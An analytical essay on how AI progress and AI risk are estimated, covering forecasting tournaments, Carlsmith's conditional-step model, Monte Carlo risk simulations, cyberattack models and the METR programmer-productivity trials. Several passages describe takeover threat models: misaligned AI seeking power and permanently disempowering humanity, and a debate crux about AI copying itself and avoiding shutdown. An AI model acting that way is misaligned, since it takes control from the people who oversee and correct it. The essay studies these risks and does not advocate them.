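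One rate is for running a model and the other is for training it, and developers can lower one cost by raising the other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in running a model takes 10 to 100 times as much computing in training. Some of the fall in running costs may therefore come from more spending on training rather than better algorithms.

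But definitions probably don't explain the whole gap between 3-fold and 20-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that the hardware-adjusted rate for running models is close to the usual rate for the main stage of training. If so, much of the gap comes from which models are chosen and how the trend is fitted. The disagreement matters for forecasts because, over three years, a 3-fold annual rate gives a 27-fold improvement and a 20-fold rate gives an 8,000-fold one.

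### The cost of complying with the EU AI Act

Regulation also has a cost. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) made headlines by claiming that the European Union's proposed AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. Mueller added in a press release that a small or medium-sized company using a "high-risk" AI system, the kind with the strictest rules, would pay up to €400,000.

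Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to an American think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. The estimate drew on the European Commission's assessment of the law, which was based on research by two consultancies and CEPS, a Brussels think tank. CEPS (2021) replied to the headlines that September, pointing out that the figures were based on its own study.

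Since both sides started from the same study, they mainly disagreed about how to get from the cost for one company to a total for Europe. An invented example shows how much the total can vary even when the cost per system stays the same. If compliance costs €10,000 per system and Europe has a million AI systems, the total is €10 billion if every system has to comply, but €1 billion if only one in ten is high-risk. If half of the companies with high-risk systems already do the required work for other reasons, the extra cost is €500 million. Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* examines both the Commission's analysis and the Center for Data Innovation's, but covers only the costs for individual organisations, not the total for the economy.

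The €31 billion figure reappears in the headline of a later article in The Parliament Magazine, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which argues against the law's timetable. It also cites an estimate by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE that compliance costs €3.3 billion a year. Mueller's total implied more than €10 billion a year by 2025, according to Tech Monitor, so even an industry group critical of the law now gives a figure less than a third as high. Both figures are estimates, not records of what companies have paid. The article asks the EU to postpone the deadlines for applying the act, which suggests that companies had yet to incur much of the cost.

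## How AI risk estimates are made and how far they differ

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so people estimate the probability of one either by asking experts and skilled forecasters or by splitting the catastrophe into steps, estimating the probability of each step and combining the results. If more work made these estimates more accurate, we would expect the people who did the work to end up with estimates that were closer together. Agreement would not prove them right, but when two estimates of the same probability differ by a factor of 100, at least one must be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

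### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various threats to humanity. Roughly half were superforecasters and the rest were experts, 32 of them in AI. The tournament had 59 questions and four stages, during which participants wrote out their reasons, worked in teams and debated members of the other group.

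The organisers could not check forecasts about 2100 in 2022, so for the long-run questions they rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers and gave prizes for persuasive explanations. The table shows the median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction.

| By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
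| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially moved the other's views. That would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners, but Karger and colleagues find it less puzzling if people mostly looked for support for what they already believed, since a wrong forecast would not embarrass them for decades. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

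Some participants later gave more mundane explanations. They said the debate covered too many questions, most of it took place in comment threads, and many people were tired of the tournament by the time experts and superforecasters met. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The tournament is therefore weaker evidence about what careful argument can achieve than its length suggests.

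Estimates also varied enormously within each group, which the medians don't show. Among superforecasters who gave nonzero answers, the highest estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty.

A median can still look precise. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the upper end of the 95% interval around the superforecasters' median was only about twice the lower end. That interval shows how much the median might change if the organisers recruited another group of similar superforecasters, but it doesn't measure how far the median is from the true risk.

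Estimates also depend on which experts are asked. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. At a meeting of people who work on preventing existential risks, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 25%. Few people would choose that work if they thought the risk was negligible, so we can't treat their median as the view of everyone who understands the subject.

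The reading material may also have influenced participants' estimates. It listed seven earlier estimates or surveys of AI risk, four of which gave exactly 5%. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that others had treated the highest published estimates of about 10% as the limit of what a sensible person could say.

The superforecasters' long-run view seems stable. In 2022 their median estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2.13%, and in the institute's 2026 survey it was 2.4%. But their median for 2030 rose from 0.01% to 0.1%, even though about half of the period had passed. The two groups may not contain the same people, so we can't tell how many individuals changed their minds.

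### Percentages and odds

The organisers also surveyed members of the public and found that the form of the question could change the answer far more than months of debate had. When people answered in percentages, their median estimate of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%. When they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", and saw examples of very unlikely events, the median was below 1 in 10 million, at least 500,000 times lower.

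People answering in percentages tend to think of numbers between 1 and 99, and 0.1% feels tiny to them. The same probability written as "one in a thousand" may feel worryingly high. Many respondents probably meant only "very unlikely" and picked a number that seemed to express that in the format they were given.

The survey changed both the format and the examples at once, so it can't show which had more effect. A better test would also give some people odds with everyday examples, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five, and others percentages with examples as rare as a fatal lightning strike.

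Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, and many already had an opinion, so the effect of format on them is probably much smaller, but nobody tested this in the tournament. The experts' median for AI extinction by 2100 was only eight times the superforecasters', so even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups.

### The concerned and the sceptical

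In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive debate between people it had chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 11 "concerned" participants, all experts, and 11 "sceptical" ones, nine of them superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and other people in effective altruism had recommended the concerned group.

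For eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, wrote forecasts, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy less than 1% of its present size (Matthews, 2024).

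| | Concerned | Sceptical | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% | 250 |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |

The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. On a logarithmic scale, which treats every doubling as equal, it shrank by only about 7%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they heard during the project.

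Misunderstanding does not seem to be the reason. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and afterwards. The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates of the long-run risk. An invented example shows how a crux can bring two people together:

| | Concerned person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 20% | 0.12% |
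| Chance that testers find a dangerous ability by 2030 | 80% | 20% |
| Estimate of catastrophe if they find it | 23% | 0.40% |
| Estimate of catastrophe if they don't | 8% | 0.05% |

Each person's present estimate is the average of their two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely they think each test result is. For the concerned person, this is 0.8 × 23% + 0.2 × 8% = 20%. The two people's estimates will be 22.6 percentage points apart if testers find the ability and about 8 points apart if they don't. If both results are equally likely, the expected gap is about 15.3 points, down from 19.9 now.

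The real cruxes would narrow the disagreement much less than this. By the institute's measure, one of the top cruxes would close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. One of the best was whether the evaluation group METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. It illustrates that theory seldom persuaded the sceptics, but a real demonstration would. Economic growth and progress on most AI abilities, which people often argue about, were not strong cruxes.

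Both groups expected AI to surpass humans in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

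When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including very low well-being and large falls in population, the medians were 40% and 30%. These medians are close, but the longer period and the wider range of outcomes could each explain that. The sceptics may have thought the same disaster would come later, or they may have thought a less complete disaster was much more likely.

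Part of the gap came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory, while a sceptic can point to history. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong and that the sceptics' resistance was strong evidence against the concerned group's case.

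Both comments have some merit, but neither shows whether 0.12% or 20% is closer to the truth. The tournament's short-run record doesn't show this either, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters performed about equally well overall.

The organisers also picked people from opposite ends of the range of opinion, so the gap between them isn't typical. The more informative result is how little the estimates moved after the participants spent dozens of hours working to understand each other.

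### A chain of conditional steps

A model at least shows where two people disagree. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 with a chain of six steps:

1. People become able to build sufficiently advanced AI by 2070.
2. They have strong incentives to build and use it.
3. Aligned AI, which does what its designers intend, is much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive to use.
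4. Some of the misaligned systems meet situations in which they seek power in harmful ways.
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power.
6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Each step's probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, so we can multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith's result was about 5%, which he later raised to about 10%. Six steps at 61% each give about 5%, and six at 68% give about 10%, so adding seven percentage points to each step roughly doubles the result. Few people could say with confidence whether a step like the third has a 61% or a 68% chance.

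*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the grant-maker Future Fund, used a similar chain to survey 42 people interested in the subject. The questions assumed that people will invent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, humanlike abilities. The essay also dropped the 2070 deadline and added a step to exclude deliberate misuse.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | All 42 | 14 self-described experts |
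|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately orders AGI to cause a catastrophe | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the chance to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| All six multiplied | 18.7% | 29.6% |
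| Direct answer to the whole question | 23.2% | 39.1% |

In both groups, the product is about a fifth to a quarter lower than the direct answer. Because the same people gave both answers, this fairly close match shows that they were reasonably consistent but doesn't show whether they were right.

In the table, the experts differ most from everyone else on whether humanity could stop an AI that was trying to take power. The essay attributes almost all of the difference in the final result to this step, which slightly overstates its effect. If we put the experts' 75.9% into the first column and leave the other steps unchanged, the product rises from 18.7% to 24.9%, which is 57% of the way to the experts' 29.6%.

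### From 18.7% to 1.6%

Multiplying the averages ignores how much people disagree about each step. To account for this disagreement, *'Dissolving' AI Risk* uses a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used to study why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picks one person's answer at random for the first step, another person's for the second, and so on, then multiplies the six answers. It repeats this 5,000 times.

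A low answer at one step affects the product more than a high one. If all six steps are 60%, the product is 4.7%. If four are 60% and the fifth is 10%, the product is at most 1.3%, even if the sixth is 100%. The risk was therefore below 3% in about half of the 5,000 runs, while it was 50% or more in about 5% of them.

The essay's best estimate of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the runs, which we get by multiplying n numbers and taking the nth root. The ordinary mean and the median were both higher. A small example shows why. Suppose we have five equally plausible values for the risk:

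| Five values | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 1%, 4%, 20%, 50% | 15% | 4% | 2.1% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 4%, 20%, 50% | 15% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 0.01%, 1%, 4%, 20%, 90% | 23% | 4% | 2.4% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest values, while the geometric mean is very sensitive to the lowest. Changing one value from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million leaves the mean at 15% but cuts the geometric mean by more than half. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero. The essay replaced the survey's 0% answers with 1% before running the model.

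If we want one probability, the mean is the right choice here. If each of the five risks in the first row applied to a fifth of many possible worlds, a catastrophe would occur in about 15% of them, so a forecast of 15% has the best expected Brier score. The geometric mean, 2.1%, would be much too low.

The simulation should also leave the mean near the original 18.7%, because when the draws are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. So the fall to 1.6% comes from reporting a different kind of average, not from new evidence in the survey that the risk is lower. The essay acknowledges that people could dispute whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds, and instead emphasizes that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

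Even that depends on treating the steps as independent. Suppose a pessimist gives each of two steps a 90% chance and an optimist gives each 10%. Multiplying the steps gives 81% for the pessimist and 1% for the optimist. Mixing their estimates for each step at random adds two combinations of 9%, so three of the four results are below 10%, although both people would reject the mixed ones. The mean also falls, from 41% to 25%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* itself calls the method "incredibly brittle" to such correlations.

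The essay also acknowledges that respondents understood "alignment" differently, and that the model covers only one AGI, so it leaves out the chance that humanity contains the first and fails with the next. With only the self-described experts' answers, 35–40% of the model's runs came out below 3%, instead of about half. Merging some of the steps, to test whether a needlessly long chain had caused the low result, hardly changed the geometric mean.

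I don't think these objections make the exercise useless.

A funder who sees the spread, and not just a single figure of 18.7% or 1.6%, can learn that the risk could plausibly be tiny or very large. The funder can also see that research on whether people could contain a hostile AI would do more than most other research to show which.

### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are easier to model than the end of humanity, because analysts have records of them. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has built nine models of how AI could increase the damage. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

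1. Choose scenarios that differ in the attacker, the target and the method.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these factors for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Choose something measurable, such as an AI system's score on a test of hacking skills, as an indicator of the risk.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change at a given score.
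6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges and calculates the total.

Suppose 200 groups each attempt five attacks a year, 4% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is 200 × 5 × 0.04 × $500,000 = $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups by 30%, the attempts per group by 40%, the success rate by 50% and the damage per success by 20%, the total more than triples, to about $66 million a year, because these factors multiply.

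*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) tested the method with nine cybersecurity experts. The experts estimated the factors for one of the nine scenarios, discussed their disagreements and then estimated the factors again. They differed greatly in how confident they were about their own uncertainty. Their estimates of AI's effect also varied more when the indicator was a harder hacking task, perhaps because they had seen less of what attackers could do with an AI that capable.

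The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. A success rate of 40% can rise by a factor of 2.5 at most, but the number of attackers could rise tenfold or a hundredfold. The closer agreement on probabilities therefore doesn't show that the experts knew more about them.

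The simulation keeps each expert's answers together and then pools the results, so it doesn't mix an optimist's answer to one step with a pessimist's answer to the next. It also preserves disagreement. If one expert expects $10–20 million in damage and another expects $100–200 million, the combined distribution has two peaks. Averaging their estimates would give about $80 million, which neither considers likely.

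Consulting nine experts for every scenario would be expensive, so Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human ones but often predicted much smaller increases in quantities, which led to lower estimates of total risk. Their uncertainty ranges were also narrower, especially for more capable AI.

There are no outcomes to show whether these narrower ranges contain the right answer often enough. The simulated experts may agree only because they share training data. The humans' wider ranges could be too wide, but that seems less likely, because people in many experiments have given ranges that were too narrow.

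In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was already higher with the AI systems available at the time than without them. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that experts can point to the specific figures they dispute, which is hard when a report only calls a risk "significant".

### Bands instead of exact figures

Another approach adapts the engineers' method of tracing how failures combine, but without trying to calculate exact probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues in which assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessors trace paths from the system to possible harms and from those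 harms back to the system, and record their assumptions.

The assessors then place each risk in a band. According to Murray and colleagues, the bands span orders of magnitude, and a matrix with ten levels combines likelihood with severity. For the likelihood, the framework suggests

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 10% and 1%, for example, gives 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. If the band runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, an assessor who puts the last probability at 0.5% instead of 1% gets 1 in 4,000, which is still in that band. An assessor who puts it at 3% gets 1 in 667, which is in the next band up.

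Bands stop people from arguing about digits that nobody can justify. But estimates in the same band can differ almost tenfold, and nearly identical estimates can fall into different bands. As with rounding in the forecasting tournaments, how much this loss of detail matters depends on how much the assessors know, which is hard to establish for AI catastrophes.

Jackson and colleagues call the framework robust and defensible, though Wisakanto is one of those colleagues. The SaferAI team, which has a rival method, thinks the framework produces a systematic but "potentially overwhelming" choice of scenarios. A thorough search for hazards makes assessors less likely to miss one, but also gives them more probabilities to guess.

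### Why the models are hard to check

The 2026 paper by Jackson and colleagues grew out of a workshop with 22 experts. One problem they describe is that traditional risk assessment assumes engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail. That assumption holds fairly well for a reactor with known parts, but a general-purpose AI system is used in settings its designers did not foresee, its reasoning is hard to inspect, and it can produce errors that look like correct answers.

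For catastrophic risks, experts disagree about the structure of the scenarios as well as the probabilities in them. If an estimate multiplies the probabilities of six steps but should have used six different ones, estimating each probability more carefully won't fix it. Bayesian networks, which represent how one event changes the probability of others, can include dependencies that simple multiplication leaves out. But each dependency requires more probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues note that it is difficult to get well-calibrated ones from experts.

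There is also little data on harm that AI has demonstrably caused. Murray and colleagues point out that the recent lack of biological attacks at least sets an upper limit on the risk of one, but the limit is loose. By the rule used for reactor accidents, ten years without an attack would exclude only a yearly chance above about 26%. If AI has changed the risk, the earlier years are also weak evidence of what it is now.

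Mistakes are easier to find in forecasts of cyberattack damage. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and the yearly totals stay flat, the modelers will have reason to look for an error. Mistakes may still go unnoticed when the predicted total is right, because an overestimate of the number of attackers can offset an underestimate of the damage per attack.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what those methods are.

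## AI forecasts that can now be checked

The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament on existential risk answered questions about the next few years as well as about 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had known outcomes, on subjects including AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons.

### The tournament's first results

Three of the questions were about how well AI would score on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). Another was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

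| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but the real evidence for them is much weaker, because multiplying assumes that the questions are independent. Language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, which raised all four results together, so the results are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

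The experts may also have done better on AI simply because specialists expect their own field to move fast. The same expectation made them less accurate on climate technology. The median expert thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air that year was 0.60 million tonnes, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

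Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Members of the public did much worse, with an average score that would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

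The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule would have missed all four AI results in the table, so its good overall record doesn't justify using it for AI forecasts.

### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute divided the participants into four groups by the accuracy of their short-run forecasts and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate forecasters had agreed about the risks, we would have some reason to trust their view.

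The tournament record therefore gives us no good reason so far to prefer either the superforecasters' long-run estimates of AI risk or the experts' higher ones. One group's estimates may still be better than the other's, and forecasting skill may still be useful over long periods.

One possibility is that luck hid a real link. A score on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise weakens correlations:

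observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(share of the variance in scores that reflects skill)

If skill accounted for 30% of the variance in scores and had a true correlation of 0.3 with beliefs about risk, the observed correlation between scores and beliefs would average about 0.16. With 169 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size would miss the link about four times in ten.

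The questions were also a poor test of the relevant knowledge. Someone can understand hydrogen prices well and know nothing about AI. Even someone who correctly predicts AI's capabilities may be wrong about whether it will be dangerous. The concerned and sceptical groups in the institute's 2023 debate disagreed mainly about that danger.

A strong correlation would also have been hard to interpret. People who assume the world changes slowly will usually be right about the next three years, and they also tend to give low estimates of catastrophe by 2100. Their short-run accuracy would make those low estimates seem more credible, even though the assumption might be badly wrong over 78 years.

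### How many questions it takes to find the better forecaster

In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, the statistician David Aldous (2021) used simulations to find how often the best forecasters win. Each simulated tournament had 100 questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 5% to 95%. When the true probability was 50%, a contestant with an error of 10 percentage points would randomly answer 40% or 60%. In two-person contests, a forecaster with a 10-point error beat one with a 15-point error 78% of the time.

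Aldous then simulated tournaments with 300 contestants whose errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 points. The winner was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the very best forecasters never won.

To see why, suppose that all 100 events have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster answers 50% every time, and the squared errors add up to a score of exactly 25. A contestant who picks 40% or 60% at random for each event has a worse expected score, 26, but the standard deviation is about 1. By luck, some of these contestants will lean the right way often enough to score below 25 and beat the perfect forecaster. With hundreds of them, the luckiest might score about 23.

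For the same example, the table shows how much the number of questions affects the perfect forecaster's chance of beating one contestant who makes random errors. A tie counts as half a win.

| Number of questions | Contestant's error is 10 points | Contestant's error is 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 69% | 87% |
| 100 | 84% | 98% |
| 400 | 98% | over 99.9% |

With only 38 questions, someone with an error of 10 points would beat a perfect forecaster nearly a third of the time. These figures assume the questions are independent. When several depend on how fast language models improve, the effective number of questions is smaller.

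The paradox is weaker when nobody is close to perfect. When Aldous raised everyone's error by at least five points, the better forecasters soon became more likely to win than the worse ones, though less so than we might expect. He acknowledges that his model treats errors as independent, whereas real forecasters read the same evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction. One good result is also much weaker evidence of skill than several in a row. The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters stayed accurate over hundreds more questions after the organisers selected them, which luck alone can't easily explain.

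### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of a larger group, 421 people who predicted the best AI scores on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
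|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five medians were almost exactly right, and only the forecast for Cybench missed by as much as 20 points. The forecasters had an advantage over those in the 2022 tournament because they were looking only one year ahead, at a time when rapid progress was already obvious. But recent experience didn't always help, and the expert panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was too low.

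The forecasts were less accurate for revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold from the correct figure, but many forecasters expected it to double or triple, so even with that figure they would have forecast at most $19.2 billion.

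They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for the models' ability to act on their own. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The score is no evidence of skill, but it is only weak evidence of poor judgement because there were just three questions and they were related.

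On forecasts that can now be checked, people who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. An accurate forecast of FrontierMath scores can't show who is right about when AI will transform the economy. Epoch AI notes that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree by decades about the economy, because one of them thinks the benchmarks measure the wrong things.

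### How much AI speeds up programmers

A randomised trial can test whether good benchmark scores lead to useful work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR, the evaluation group, ran with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task.

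Before the results were known, METR also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the outcome. The experts read a detailed description of the trial, and METR offered to pay them for accuracy.

| Who estimated, or what METR measured | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% |
| The programmers, beforehand | −24% |
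| The programmers, afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

AI made the programmers slower, yet afterwards they still thought it had made them faster. The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is very uncertain, but the forecasts fall far outside that range.

The programmers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. Like the railway budgets, their estimates were informative about individual cases, but most of them shared a large error.

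Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programming. The projects were old and large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on theirs for five years on average. AI may help much more with a small new project or unfamiliar code.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. METR (2026) reports that working time fell by 18% among ten programmers from the first trial, with an interval from a 38% fall to a 9% rise. Among 47 new participants, it fell by 4%, with an interval from a 15% fall to a 9% rise.

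These figures probably understate the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 20% of the total time, but the trial would show no saving if the programmer held back those four tasks.

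The interval for the new participants is about half as wide as the original group's. Recruiting more participants of the same kind would make the estimated effect on the remaining tasks more precise, but the tasks people care most about would still be missing. METR regards its data as very weak evidence about the size of the effect and is redesigning the study.

Asking people directly gives much higher figures. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building a dashboard for their data.

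On one of the value questions, the median answer was 2 times for March 2026, and the respondents forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. If METR repeats the survey and gets 2.5, they will have predicted their own later answers well, but their actual productivity could still be different. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could examine the finished work of two and was confident that both had exaggerated.

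Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that AI coding tools have more than doubled what a researcher there produces. The inference assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

### The AI 2027 timeline model

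How much AI speeds up programming also matters in *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The scenario describes, month by month, how AI could take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027.

In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that a more specific story is less likely to come true but gives people more to examine. If a scenario contains ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. A detailed scenario can still be useful even though its authors don't expect events to follow it exactly.

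The scenario came with a mathematical model of when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model starts from METR's time horizon, which measures AI ability by the length of the tasks it can do. An 80% time horizon of one hour means the AI succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a person an hour. This version extrapolates the horizon's growth to a threshold, which Lifland set at ten years and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic set at a month and a half.

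In June 2025, the blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, argued that a few weakly supported assumptions largely determined the answer. The authors gave about 40–45% probability to a curve in which the horizon starts at 15 minutes, first doubles in 4.5 months, and then takes 10% less time for each further doubling. The time needed for n doublings is therefore

4.5 months × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

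The total never exceeds 45 months, no matter how large n is. The curve reaches infinity at that point, regardless of the starting horizon or the threshold.

The table shows how long this takes to reach Lifland's threshold, counting ten years as 20,000 working hours. The last column starts from 15 nanoseconds, an absurdly short time that a Reddit user tried as a test of the model. To keep the comparison simple, the figures leave out the model's other steps, such as the extra progress from AI helping with research.

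| Time for each further doubling | Starting from 15 minutes | Starting from 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 73 months | 234 months |
| 5% less | 51 months | 84 months |
| 10% less | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% less | 28 months | 30 months |

With the 10% assumption, making the first AI 60 billion times less capable delays the superhuman coder by only eight months, while changing the 10% to 5% delays it by 14 months. Yet the original model used a fixed 10%, so its wide range of dates left out one of the most important uncertainties.

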